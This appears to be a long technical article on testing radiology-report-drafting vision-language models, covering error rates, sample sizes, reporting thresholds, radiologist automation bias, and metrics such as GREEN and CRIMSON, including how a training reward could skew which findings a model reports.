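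Reviewers disagreed with 5.5% of the CT reports written without drafts and considered the discrepancy important in 4.4% of the reports, or four-fifths of the disagreements. That share is oddly high, since fewer than one disagreement in ten changed the patient's care in the study of injured patients that Geijer and Geijer reviewed. Aidoc's reviewers probably let most small disagreements pass, so the agreement rates of 94% to 97% mean little by themselves.

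Smaller studies suggest something similar. In a 2025 study covered by AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model validated in chest x-ray study*, five radiologists read 758 chest X-rays, using AIRead's drafts for some of the readings. The drafts saved an average of 14 seconds per image and helped the radiologists detect certain findings. In the live-care study by Huang and colleagues, which included 11,980 readings with drafts, only speed improved.

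None of this measures how often the drafts themselves are wrong. A radiologist may correct a dangerous draft, and the final report then looks fine, or may accept an invented finding that they would never have reported alone. A developer needs grades for the unedited draft to set a training reward, but grades for the final report matter more when deciding whether a hospital should use the tool. A study that graded both versions would serve both purposes and show which errors radiologists catch.

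### Designing a test

A test should include human reports on the same cases, because a model's error rate is hard to interpret without a human rate for comparison. Graders flagged an invented finding in 17% of the angiography model's reports, but also in 14% of the doctors' reports. The human reports should be written under normal working conditions, with the same information that the model had. In Seoul, the radiologists may have had information that the models lacked, including the CT result.

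Graders should see one report at a time, as in the angiography study, so that they don't notice an omission in one report only because another report includes the finding. This requires more graders, because each can judge only one report per patient without remembering the images. Testers can also improve blinding by removing disclaimers and putting all the reports in the same layout. They shouldn't shorten a model's report, though, because burying a finding in 275 words is a real defect.

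Using several graders makes each grade more reliable but doesn't add patients. The 1,434 ratings in Seoul describe 478 X-rays, and the number of X-rays determines how much the study can show about rare errors. The systematic review gives the same warning about its 8,580 ratings.

Serious errors should be reported as a separate rate, because an average can hide them. Suppose, over 1,000 reports, one model makes 100 trivial errors worth 1 point each and another makes 10 dangerous errors worth 10 points each. Both average 0.1 points per report. Even a separate rate for 3b grades can hide failures on particular findings. MedGemma's 3b rate was only 3 percentage points above the radiologists', but it found 2 of the 9 pneumothoraxes and they found 7. No model or radiologist detected any of the 10 cases of miliary nodules (tiny spots scattered through both lungs, which can be a sign of tuberculosis)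 or the one case of free air in the abdomen. X-rays often don't show these findings, but a test that reports only overall rates would not reveal that every case was missed.

### How many cases a test needs

Suppose graders check 300 reports and find no serious errors. If the model's true rate is p, the probability of that happening is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The usual convention is to rule out any rate that would make the result less than 5% likely. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives p = 0.0099, so the test shows only that the rate is probably below about 1%. For n reports the limit is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three:

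| Reports graded, with no serious error | Serious error rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Many studies are too small to rule out rare but serious errors. In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, three radiologists read 50 X-rays with and without AI help, with the order varied so that neither condition always came first. This is a careful way to compare how radiologists work, but even if all 50 reports were perfect, the true rate of serious errors could still be one report in 18. Alzughaibi had one radiologist look through 100 of RadVLM's reports, which are enough to find common kinds of failure but too few to rule out rare ones.

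Showing a serious error rate below the private practice's 0.42% would take about 710 reports with no serious errors, which is hard even for a good model. A model whose true rate was exactly 0.42% would make three serious errors on average in that many reports, and would have only a 5% chance of making none.

Comparing a model with radiologists takes more cases still. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates, p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% level, each group needs roughly

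n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

reports. If radiologists make serious errors in 0.42% of ordinary reports and the model makes twice as many, n is about 5,600. If the testers choose harder cases, so that the rates are 5% and 10%, n falls to about 430. Grading both sources on the same patients can reduce the number further.

Testers, like developers collecting training cases, have to seek out dangerous findings. If a model caught all 59 pneumothoraxes in a test, it would probably miss fewer than 5% of them in general. Huang and colleagues' hospitals had one unexpected, urgent pneumothorax in about 2,960 X-rays, so a random sample would need some 175,000 X-rays to include 59. The nine in Seoul were too few, because a model that found all of them could still have been missing up to 28% of pneumothoraxes. The tools are also being extended to more findings. *Aidoc wins breakthrough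 nod for AI that reads chest X-rays* (Reuter, 2026) describes a feature that would draft reports covering more than 100. Testing each finding on 59 positive cases would take up to 5,900 cases, so testers will have to concentrate on the most dangerous findings.

A test set with many dangerous findings understates the share of a model's reported findings that are false, unless testers adjust the results for how common those findings are in ordinary practice. Suppose a test set has 300 X-rays with a pneumothorax and 300 without, and a model finds every real one and falsely reports one in 1% of the others. In the test, it reports 300 real pneumothoraxes and 3 false ones. At the frequency in Huang and colleagues' data, the same model would report about 30 false ones for every urgent one it found.

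## What invented and missed findings cost

A model that reports 30 false pneumothoraxes for every urgent one may still be worth using if a false report does the patient little harm and a miss can be fatal. A developer has to set a penalty for each error before training starts. The right penalty depends on how much harm the error would cause and whether the supervising radiologist corrects it in the draft first.

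### Where invented findings come from

The best-understood invention is a comparison with an earlier scan that the model was never given. Radiologists usually have the patient's previous images, so they write "unchanged" or "new since the last study". *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors* (2022) found such wording in 76.3% of the reports in MIMIC-CXR, a dataset used to train many models. This is a slight overcount, because "change" can also describe a disease. A VLM trained on these reports with only the current image learns to include comparisons but has no way to learn which ones are true.

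*Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation* (2023) tested this explanation by changing the training text. At first, 43.0% of the model's reports referred to earlier reports it had not received. Deleting sentences with such references from the training reports and retraining the model from scratch cut the references in its own reports by 99.8%, while its score on a standard list of findings fell by 4.0%.

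A model trained without comparisons also cannot make them when earlier scans are available, as Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Suppressing Prior-Comparison Hallucinations in Radiology Report Generation via Semantically Decoupled Latent Steering*. Their alternative shifts the model's internal activations away from a direction associated with comparisons while it writes. This lowered a measure of invented comparisons by only about a fifth, from 0.237 to 0.189, but a hospital could switch off the adjustment for patients with earlier scans.

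Models also invent anatomy and disease. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) found that the CT model Merlin reported a hysterectomy in 84% of abdominal scans, and in 86% of those whose reference report described a prostate. Another model, CT-CHAT, reported atelectasis in 57% of the scans whose reference report mentioned it and in 49% of those whose reference report did not, so its mention of atelectasis carries almost no information about the patient. For a third model, NV-Reason-CT, the figures were 47% and 11%.

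Some systems retrieve reports on similar-looking images and put them in the prompt. This adds another source of error, because the model can copy a finding from another patient's report. *When Retrieval Hurts* (2026) calls this retrieval-induced hallucination.

### Where missed findings come from

Most sentences in most reports describe normal anatomy, so when the image shows only a weak sign of disease, the most likely next sentence is still a normal one. If an X-ray supports a 30% probability of a small pneumothorax, a model that always writes the more likely sentence will write "no pneumothorax" for every such patient and be wrong for 30 in every 100.

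*Generating Reports or Repeating Templates?* (Maye-Lasserre, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in four models that write chest CT reports. The models found 19–30% of the most common abnormalities and 0–9% of the rarest, in text that read like a radiologist's. The paper's own system, CLarGen, runs a classifier for 18 abnormalities, then has a language model write up the results. It found 63% of the rare abnormalities and 62% of the common ones, yet it scored lowest of the five systems on BLEU, a measure of word overlap. CLarGen also uses a different image encoder, so separating detection from writing may not explain all of the improvement.

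The same model can invent common findings and miss rare ones. *HalluCXR* (Wang and Li, 2026) tested six models, mostly general-purpose, on 856 chest X-rays. The models most often invented lung opacities and pleural effusions, at rates of 30% and 28%, and they missed 75% of fractures and 71% of pneumothoraxes. These miss rates are rough because only 18 images showed a fracture and 21 a pneumothorax. Combining the six models' answers by voting cut inventions by up to 85% but increased omissions. Voting would be expected to do both, since it removes findings that only one model reported, including rare ones that are real.

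Reference reports contribute to misses by leaving out findings. These omissions are often harmless. *SemEnrich* (2026), which fills in unstated normal findings, added "normal heart size" to 22% of the MIMIC-CXR training reports. But even harmless omissions affect the scores. When *Reporting Practice Matters* (Jeong, Li and colleagues, 2026) condensed the normal findings in the reference reports without changing their clinical meaning, the third-place model on one metric rose to first.

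Abnormalities left out of the radiologist's report do more damage. If an emergency radiologist sees an old fracture but doesn't mention it because it seems unimportant, training treats the fracture as absent. The model may then leave out similar fractures in patients for whom they matter, such as a child with unexplained injuries.

### Testing whether a model used the image

One way to separate language habits from vision is to change the picture but keep the question. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) did this with 2,548 yes-or-no questions, most of them about whether an X-ray showed a particular finding. They replaced each X-ray with one from another patient, who either did or did not match the first patient on that finding.

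Three of the five VLMs clearly used the image, but only partly. When the X-ray was replaced with one that called for the opposite answer, they kept 46–52% of the answers they had originally got right. A fourth model, LLaVA-Med-7B, answered yes to every question. The fifth changed its answers about as often when the finding stayed the same as when it differed. A language model that received no images scored 92% on a set of questions in which every finding was present, because it nearly always answered yes.

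Given random noise or a photograph of a cat instead of an X-ray, the three image-using models said no whenever they answered a question about a finding. In a report, that habit would produce missed findings, whereas LLaVA-Med's would produce invented ones. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found the opposite with more open questions. When they asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose medical images that they had not supplied, it named diseases more often than it called the image normal. A model's tendency to invent or miss findings therefore depends partly on the prompt, so developers should test the model with the prompt that the hospital will use.

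A model can mention visual details without using them. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a model trained by reinforcement learning on medical images made claims about what it saw in 70% of its responses. In about 61% of those responses, its answer stayed the same whatever image it received.

These experiments mostly used questions rather than full reports, but the method also applies to reports. A developer could have the model write one report from the real image, one from a blank image and one from a similar-looking image with a different diagnosis. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) proposes these conditions, among others. A finding that appears in all three reports probably comes from learned patterns rather than the image. When the model misses a finding, asking about it directly, as in the pancreas example earlier, helps show whether the model failed to detect it or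 detected it but left it out of the report.

### What happens to the patient

A missed finding delays treatment, and nothing in the report prompts anyone to look again. The patient may find out only when symptoms get worse or a later scan shows a larger tumour.

An invented finding usually leads to another test, which often reveals the mistake. But by then the patient has been through worry, radiation and perhaps a biopsy. In an emergency there may be no time for another test, as with the newborn whose doctors inserted a chest tube because of a skin fold.

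Li and colleagues note that when a report invents a comparison with an earlier scan, a false "stable" can delay treatment and a false "worsening" can lead to an unnecessary procedure. Alzughaibi makes a similar point about negation. Changing "no evidence of pneumonia" to "pneumonia" can lead to needless treatment, and the reverse change can give false reassurance. These are plausible consequences rather than measured harm to patients from VLM reports.

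### Which error the supervising radiologist catches

An invented finding is easier to check than an omission, because the radiologist can see from the draft what to look for. Knowable Magazine distinguishes automation bias, which is believing too much in a machine's results, from automation complacency, which is trusting the machine when it overlooks something.

The most direct comparison comes from mammography. Taib, Partridge and colleagues, in *Automation bias in action*, tracked the eye movements of 10 experienced British screening readers. The readers assessed mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, with a commercial tool that marks suspicious areas. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives these median results:

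| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers that the AI missed: share the readers found | 71% | 39% |
| Normal cases that the AI wrongly marked: share the readers correctly cleared | 21% | 39% |

The AI's failure to mark cancers made readers much worse at finding them, but its false marks did not make readers recall more healthy women. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, reports the researchers' explanation that readers searched less when the tool failed to mark the right area.

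But the final error rates were the same. With AI, readers still missed 61% of the cancers that the tool had missed, and wrongly recalled 61% of the healthy women it had marked. Both changes could also mean that readers recalled fewer women overall in the second round. The tool also gave each mark a score, and some false marks with low scores may have reassured readers. In one normal case, the highest score was 35 out of 100, and the number of readers who recalled the woman fell from six to two. With only 14 cases of each type, the study supports but doesn't settle the view that omissions are harder to catch.

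Readers don't reliably reject false findings either. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers corrected the AI's false positives in 63% of benign large calcifications but only 21% of benign masses. Invented findings that resemble serious disease may be the hardest to dismiss.

Wrong AI suggestions can mislead even very experienced radiologists, though less often than they mislead inexperienced ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings for mammograms, supposedly from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 80% and 20%.

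Radiologists can also learn to ignore a poor tool. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* (Sodhi-Kalra, Jha and Digumarthy, 2026) compared a nodule detector's output with 650 signed reports by radiologists at Massachusetts General Hospital who could see that output. The two differed in 84% of cases, and about three-fifths of these involved nodules that could affect the patient's care. A senior radiologist reviewed the disagreements and sided with the original report in all but two.

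Unlike a mark on an image, a VLM's draft is already written as a finished report. *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) tested simulated drafts of chest CT reports. Half the drafts contained one to three deliberate errors, and three readers edited the drafts. An independent radiologist found an average of 0.27 serious errors per final report, against 0.38 when readers started from a normal template. That is about 8 errors in 30 reports against 11 in 29, so the difference means little. The software highlighted every abnormal finding in the draft, which would have drawn attention to invented findings but not to missed ones, and the results do not separate the two.

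One radiologist's check is also incomplete. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), three radiologists reviewed the same AI-written reports, and 295 of the 369 corrections were each made by only one of them. On average, then, each radiologist made fewer than half of the total.

### The reporting threshold

Suppose a model estimates that a finding is present with probability p. Let F be the cost of reporting it when it is absent and M the cost of missing it when it is present, each measured against a correct report. Reporting the finding then has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and leaving it out has an expected cost of pM. Reporting is the better choice when

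(1 − p)F < pM, or p > F / (F + M).

The right-hand side is the reporting threshold. The costs below are illustrative, and the last two columns apply them to 100 patients who each have a 30% probability of the finding:

| Finding | Cost of a miss | Threshold | Cost if all 100 are reported | Cost if none are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tension pneumothorax | M = 20F | 1/21, about 5% | 70F | 600F |
| Finding with equal costs | M = F | 50% | 70F | 30F |
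| Benign rib variant | M = F/4 | 80% | 70F | 7.5F |

A rib variant is a harmless difference in the shape or number of the ribs. Missing one hardly matters, but reporting one that isn't there clutters the report and could lead to another scan.

The model described earlier, which always writes the likelier sentence, in effect uses a 50% threshold for every finding. With these penalties, it would leave out every tension pneumothorax with a probability between 5% and 50%, and report rib variants that it should leave out.

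The threshold is useful only if the probabilities are accurate, so that findings given a 5% probability are present about 1 time in 20. A model's stated confidence is a poor substitute. When Wang and Li prompted several models for their confidence, one of them, Qwen2-VL, gave a confidence of 100% in 89% of its responses. Nearly three-quarters of those responses contained a hallucination, which in their study includes omissions.

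Supervision changes the threshold when the radiologist catches one error more often than the other. If the radiologist removes a share a of invented findings and restores a share b of missed ones, the threshold becomes

(1 − a)F / [(1 − a)F + (1 − b)M].

If M = 4F, the threshold is 20% without supervision. If the radiologist catches a hypothetical 80% of invented findings and 40% of missed ones, the threshold falls to 0.2 / (0.2 + 2.4), or about 8%. In the mammography study, however, readers let both errors through at the same rate, which would leave the threshold at 20%. The formula also leaves out the radiologist's time, which in that study was 25 seconds for a case with no marks and 34 seconds for a case with four or more.

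### Net benefit

Net benefit is the standard way to compare clinical prediction models when the two errors have different costs. For n patients and a threshold t, it is

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t),

where TP is the number of correctly reported findings and FP the number of invented ones. Since t = F/(F + M), the factor t/(1 − t) equals F/M. Net benefit therefore counts each correct finding as 1 and subtracts each invented one at its cost relative to a miss. Reporting nothing scores 0.

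The nodule counts from *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, given in the previous section, show how much the threshold matters. At a threshold of 20%, for example, AIRead's 41 real and 46 invented nodules among 478 patients give a net benefit of (41 − 46 × 0.25)/478, or 6.2 per 100 patients. The full results, also per 100 patients, are:

| Threshold | Radiologists | AIRead | MedGemma |
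|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (M = 19F) | 4.7 | 8.1 | 5.6 |
| 20% (M = 4F) | 4.2 | 6.2 | 3.0 |
| 50% (M = F) | 2.5 | −1.0 | −6.9 |

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false report, both models do better than the radiologists. If the two errors are equally bad, both models do worse than a report that never mentions a nodule. AIRead and the radiologists tie at a threshold of about 34%, where a miss is roughly twice as bad as a false report.

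The same reasoning explains a discouraging result from Corbière and colleagues. They counted clinically significant errors in reports written by models and in a fixed template that describes every patient as normal. Some chest X-ray models beat the template. On MIMIC-CXR, the best model made 2.08 errors per report, compared with 2.53 for the template. But in 38 of 41 tests of CT models, the model did significantly worse than the template.

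The template invents nothing and misses every finding, so a model beats it only by reporting more correct findings than invented ones. Counting both errors equally in this way amounts to calculating net benefit at a threshold of 50%. If misses counted more than inventions, some of the CT models that lost to the template would beat it. A model that reports one correct and two invented findings per scan makes one more error than the template, but it is the better choice if a miss counts more than twice as much as an invention. The radiologist would still have to delete the two invented findings.

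### Whose costs should count

Every hospital could use the same error weights. Guan, Hou and colleagues (2024) took a step toward this in *A Clinically-Informed Framework for Evaluating Vision-Language Models in Radiology Report Generation*, working with physicians to rate 12 types of error as low, medium or high risk. Fixed weights make models comparable and stop developers from choosing weights that favor their own products.

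The same error can do different amounts of harm in different settings. In emergency care, a missed pneumothorax can kill within hours, while a doctor at the bedside can quickly check a falsely reported one. In screening, most people are healthy, and a false finding can lead to a series of tests they would not otherwise have had. In follow-up, the most harmful error may be misreporting whether a known tumour has grown.

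The threshold should change only when the consequences of an error change. A disease's rarity isn't a reason to raise the threshold, because rarity should already have lowered p.

Corbière and colleagues let the reason for the scan affect the grade. Omitting "no pulmonary embolism" (no clot in the lung's arteries) is a critical omission if the doctor ordered the scan to look for one, and a routine omission if the statement answers no clinical question. They also store each error separately, so a hospital could apply its own weights to the same record. The best compromise is probably to publish the counts with the net benefit at several thresholds and let each service choose the threshold that fits its patients.

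Someone still has to decide which errors are clinically significant, and experts disagree. Corbière and colleagues had a language model insert errors meant to be clinically significant into CT reports. The radiologists who reviewed the reports rated only 29% of the errors they detected as clinically significant. They also agreed less about the number of significant errors in a report (rank correlation 0.40) than about the total number (0.69).

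Taib and colleagues want vendors to prioritize avoiding misses without increasing the number of marks. They reason that readers can dismiss false marks. Lowering an existing model's cut-off to avoid misses would produce more marks, so a vendor would need a better model to meet both goals.

Radiologists know what a shadow might be, and the treating doctor knows what would follow from reporting it, as the respiratory physician did for the 80-year-old man with the lung nodule. But neither can tell from that expertise how many needless scans are worth one earlier cancer diagnosis. Patients have a strong claim to be asked, because they undergo the needless scans and are harmed by the missed cancers. Suppose patients would accept 10 needless scans to avoid one missed cancer, and their radiologists would accept 4. The patients' threshold for reporting a nodule would be a 1/11, or 9%, probability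 of cancer, and the radiologists' would be 20%. A nodule with a 15% probability would meet the patients' threshold but not the radiologists'.

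## Automatic scores, from counting errors to weighing them

A single training run produces 1.2 million drafts, too many for patients or radiologists to weigh every error, so a program has to do it. Whoever writes the program decides, sometimes without meaning to, how serious a missed finding is compared with an invented one. The earliest scores measured only how closely a draft resembled the reference report. Newer ones use an LLM judge, a language model that compares the two reports and lists the errors. The most detailed score of this kind, CRIMSON, also weights each error by severity, and it ranks finished reports much as radiologists do. But a model trained to maximise its average CRIMSON score would learn to report a tension pneumothorax only when it was more than 60% sure.

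### Words, labels and entities

BLEU, a machine translation score from 2002, measures the share of a draft's words and short phrases that also occur in the reference, with a deduction if the draft is too short. *GREEN* (Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates its main weakness with the reference "pleural effusion present". The drafts "pleural effusion is present" and "pleural effusion not present" each share three of their four words with it, so both score 0.75, even though the second contradicts the reference.

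CheXbert assigns a status to each of 14 fixed labels for chest findings in a report, so that a program can compare labels instead of words. The status distinguishes a finding that is present from one the report rules out. But the labels don't record which side a finding is on, and a disease outside the list doesn't affect the score.

RadGraph F1 works with whatever clinical terms the report contains. *Vision-language models for medical report generation and visual question answering* explains that a program turns each report into a graph whose nodes are terms such as "effusion" and whose edges are the relations between them, such as where the effusion is. The metric counts the nodes that match between the draft and the reference, then the edges. It calculates an F1 score for each, which is high only if most of the draft's items are in the reference and vice versa. RadGraph F1 is the average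 of the two scores.

In the effusion example, RadGraph F1 gives the correct draft 1.0 and the false one 0.5, presumably because "pleural" still matches. That is too high for a draft that says the opposite of the truth. *RadSEM* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by splitting both reports into single statements and never matching two that can't both be true. In 597 of 599 tests, a rewording that kept the meaning scored higher than one that reversed it.

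### ReXVal: six radiologists count errors

To find out which of these scores to trust, researchers needed human judgements, and most have used ReXVal. According to *Radiology Report Expert Evaluation (ReXVal) Dataset*, six board-certified radiologists compared four candidate reports with the reference report for each of 50 studies from MIMIC-CXR. They counted the errors in six categories, and recorded whether each was clinically significant:

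- a false finding
- a missed finding
- a wrong location
- a wrong severity
- a comparison with an earlier scan that the reference does not make
- a missing comparison that describes a change

The candidates were taken from the dataset's training reports, not written by a VLM. Each was the training report closest to the reference according to a particular automatic score. ReXVal therefore shows how radiologists count errors in a real report about a different patient, and these may differ from the errors a model makes.

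In the first results, as summarised in *Faithful AI in Medicine*, BLEU and the label-based score matched the radiologists poorly, and RadGraph F1 did better. The same researchers then built RadCliQ, a mix of earlier scores weighted to predict the radiologists' error counts. It matched the radiologists better still, but a developer can't tell from a RadCliQ value what is wrong with the report.

Most of these comparisons use Kendall's tau (τ). It takes every pair of reports and subtracts the share that the score and the radiologists put in opposite orders from the share that they put in the same order. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.63 means the same order for about 82% of pairs. Ostmeier and colleagues give these figures for the total number of errors in ReXVal:

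| Score | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.35 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.57 |
| RadCliQ | 0.61 |
| GREEN | 0.63 |
| Number of errors that GREEN's judge lists | 0.79 |
| Radiologists with each other | 0.81 |

The last row needs care because, elsewhere in the paper, Ostmeier and colleagues put the agreement between radiologists on the same reports at 0.48 to 0.64. The higher figure may come from comparing each radiologist with the group average. Whether a score has "reached expert agreement" on ReXVal depends on which figure one uses.

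Radiologists also agree much less on individual error categories than on total counts. In *ReEvalMed*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) correlated the six radiologists' counts within each category. For significant missed findings, the average correlation between two radiologists was 0.41 to 0.45, depending on which score was used to choose the candidate reports. For significant errors of severity it was 0.24 to 0.40, and for insignificant errors it was never above about 0.32 and sometimes slightly negative. The dataset also doesn't record why a radiologist considered an error significant. A developer can use ReXVal to check whether a score distinguishes good reports from bad ones, but it is poorly suited to checking whether the score weighs invented findings correctly against missed ones.

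### GREEN

GREEN was among the first scores to have a language model read both reports and explain its verdict. Ostmeier and colleagues had GPT-4 annotate 100,000 pairs of chest X-ray reports using the ReXVal categories, then trained a model with 7 billion parameters to do the same, so that hospitals could run it without sending reports elsewhere. The score is

GREEN = matched findings / (matched findings + clinically significant errors),

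or 0 if nothing matches. Errors that the judge considers insignificant don't count.

This is enough to rank the two reports correctly in the tension pneumothorax example from the first section. The fluent report matched four normal statements but missed the pneumothorax and the shift, so it scores 4/6, or 0.67. The clumsy report matched both abnormal statements, and leaving out normal ones is not a significant error, so it scores 2/2, or 1.

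But 0.67 is a high score for a report that could lead to the patient's death. If the reference contained ten more normal statements and the fluent report repeated them all, the report would score even higher, at 14/16, or 0.88. GREEN also counts every significant error equally, whether a missed tension pneumothorax or a missed nodule that needs a follow-up scan.

In the table above, simply counting the errors that GREEN's judge lists tracks the radiologists' counts much better than the score from GREEN's formula does, at 0.79 against 0.63. Ostmeier and colleagues point out that radiologists also consider what a report gets right when choosing between reports, so they asked two radiologists to choose between pairs of model-written reports. GREEN's score matched their choices 62% of the time and the error count 57%. With so few pairs, that difference could easily be due to chance.

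### How CRIMSON weighs a finding

Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026), in *CRIMSON*, replace GREEN's division into significant and insignificant with four levels of severity. They adapted the levels from *ReFiSco*, an earlier dataset in which radiologists scored the errors in reports, with advice from cardiothoracic radiologists. The judge, GPT-5.2, extracts the abnormal findings from both reports and gives each one a weight:

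| Level | Weight w | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 1 | Tension pneumothorax |
| Actionable, not urgent | 0.5 | Nodule, moderate pleural effusion, consolidation |
| Not actionable | 0.25 | Extra rib in the neck, correctly placed tube |
| Expected or benign | 0 | Worn spine, winding aorta in an older patient |

The judge's input also includes the patient's age and the reason for the scan, if they are available. Calcium in the aorta has a weight of 0 in a 75-year-old but may have a weight of 0.5 in a 25-year-old, for whom it is unusual. This avoids fixing a finding's severity by its name, which was the problem with free air in the abdomen. CRIMSON leaves out normal findings because radiologists differ so much in how many they mention.

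If a finding appears in both reports, the judge checks for eight kinds of attribute error: location, severity, shape or appearance, measurement, certainty, underinterpretation, overinterpretation, and change over time. Only errors that could alter treatment are penalized, at 0.5 each. For example, calling a large effusion "small" is penalized, but calling a small one "tiny" is not. Lung nodule measurements are penalized if they are off by more than 2 mm for a nodule under 6 mm, or more than 4 mm for a larger one.

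The score then takes four steps:

1. Each matched finding earns w × w/(w + E), where E is the sum of its attribute penalties. With no penalties, it earns its full weight. The total is the credit, C.
2. The weights of the invented findings add up to a total, I.
3. If the reference report contains findings with a total weight W above 0, the raw score is S = (C − I)/W. If W is 0, a draft with no invented findings scores 1, and any other has S = −I.
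4. A raw score of 0 or more is the final score. A negative one becomes −A/(1 + A), where A = I − C, so that no report scores below −1.

A missed finding adds nothing to the score and has no separate penalty, but its weight still counts in W. When the reference contains an abnormal finding, a draft that describes the X-ray as normal scores exactly 0. Baharoon and colleagues chose this zero point because a radiologist without a draft could start from a normal template. Correcting a draft with a negative score would probably take longer than filling in the template.

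### Would a radiologist accept the order?

Suppose the reference report contains a tension pneumothorax (weight 1) and a moderate pleural effusion (weight 0.5), so W is 1.5. The table below shows how some possible drafts would score, with GREEN for comparison. The GREEN column assumes that its judge counts only these findings and treats a finding on the wrong side as an error, not a match.

| Draft | CRIMSON | GREEN |
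|---|---|---|
| Both findings correct | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Both named, but pneumothorax on the wrong side | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| Both correct, plus an invented nodule | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Effusion missing | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Pneumothorax missing | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Both correct, plus two invented nodules | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| "Normal chest X-ray" | 0 | 0 |

If the report puts the pneumothorax on the wrong side, that finding scores 1 × 1/(1 + 0.5), or 0.67, and the effusion contributes 0.5, so the total score is 1.17/1.5, or 0.78. If the report instead invents a nodule, the total score is (1.5 − 0.5)/1.5, or 0.67.

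CRIMSON is clearly better than GREEN at separating the missed pneumothorax from the missed effusion. Its score in the second row, for the pneumothorax reported on the wrong side, is harder to defend. A doctor who acts on that report could put a drain into the healthy side of the chest while pressure builds up on the other, whereas the invented nodule would probably lead to a CT scan. Baharoon and colleagues argue that a finding with a wrong detail still draws the supervising radiologist's attention to the problem. That is reasonable if a radiologist will check the draft against the image, since a large pneumothorax on the other side would be hard to overlook. If the report might reach the emergency department unchecked, most radiologists would probably rank the wrong-side report below the one with the invented nodule.

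The penalty is low because the formula takes away only a third of the credit for an urgent finding when it has a single significant attribute error, compared with half for an actionable finding and two-thirds for one that is not actionable. Counting the wrong-side pneumothorax as one missed finding and one invented finding, which is also defensible, would lower the draft's score from 0.78 to −0.33.

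Two invented nodules, weighted 0.5 each, also carry the same total penalty as the missed tension pneumothorax, weighted 1, though few doctors would consider two unnecessary CT scans as bad as a patient's death. Baharoon and colleagues write that missing a life-threatening abnormality should dominate the evaluation, but with these weights three invented nodules outweigh it.

### How CRIMSON performed against radiologists

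Baharoon and colleagues tested CRIMSON in three ways. The first was ReXVal, where they compared scores with the number of clinically significant errors, separately for the four groups of 50 candidates. The figures are Kendall's τ:

| Score used to choose the candidates | GREEN | CRIMSON | GREEN's error count | CRIMSON's weighted error count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXbert | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
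| BERTScore (similarity of meaning) | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| BLEU | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

CRIMSON is ahead of GREEN in two groups and behind in two, and the confidence intervals overlap heavily. It is ahead in all four on Pearson's correlation, though, which ranges from 0.71 to 0.84. As with GREEN, adding up the errors works better than using the finished score, because the radiologists in this test also counted errors.

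For the second test, RadJudge, the team wrote 30 cases in which three cardiothoracic radiologists agreed on how to order two or more candidate reports. CRIMSON got all 30 right. GREEN got 10, CheXbert, RadCliQ and a score called RaTEScore got 8 each, and BLEU got 4. But the cases illustrate principles that the team had built into CRIMSON. Three of them depend on the patient's age or the reason for the scan, and every score except CRIMSON failed all three. RadJudge shows that CRIMSON does what its designers intended and that older scores do not, but an independent test would need cases written by someone else.

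The third, RadPref, is less tailored. Three cardiothoracic radiologists rated two candidate reports for each of 100 references, from 1 (completely wrong or dangerous) to 5 (equivalent to the reference). The candidates included reports by MedGemma, reports on other patients and edited versions of the reference. CRIMSON matched the radiologists' preferences more closely than any other score tested. It did less well at predicting how many significant errors they had found. Corbière and colleagues report that RadFact, which checks whether each statement in one report follows from the other report, was the best of the older scores at predicting that number.

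The three RadPref radiologists also graded the severity of each error. GPT-5.2 chose the same level as they did in 82%, 81% and 75% of cases respectively, and a smaller MedGemma model, trained on 140,000 pairs annotated by GPT-5, did so in 80%, 77% and 74%. These rates can't be compared with the kappas of 0.11 to 0.20 in the RADPEER studies, because they cover only errors that both the judge and the radiologist had identified, and they include agreement by chance. If 60% of the errors were at one level and the rest were split 20%, 15% and 5%, chance alone would produce 42% agreement, and a rate of 80% would mean a kappa of about 0.65, which would still be good.

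Most of the disagreements were between neighbouring levels, but even these matter for the score. Moving an error from "urgent" to "actionable" halves its weight, and moving it from "not actionable" to "benign" reduces its weight to zero.

### What a model would learn by maximising CRIMSON

All three tests compare finished reports with a known reference. A model writes its report without access to the reference, so it has to either mention or omit a finding that may not be there. The thresholds that follow are calculated from CRIMSON's formulas and don't appear in the paper.

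Suppose an X-ray may show one urgent finding, with probability p, and is otherwise normal. The four possible scores are:

| | Finding in the reference | Finding not in the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Model reports it | 1 | −0.5 |
| Model leaves it out | 0 | 1 |

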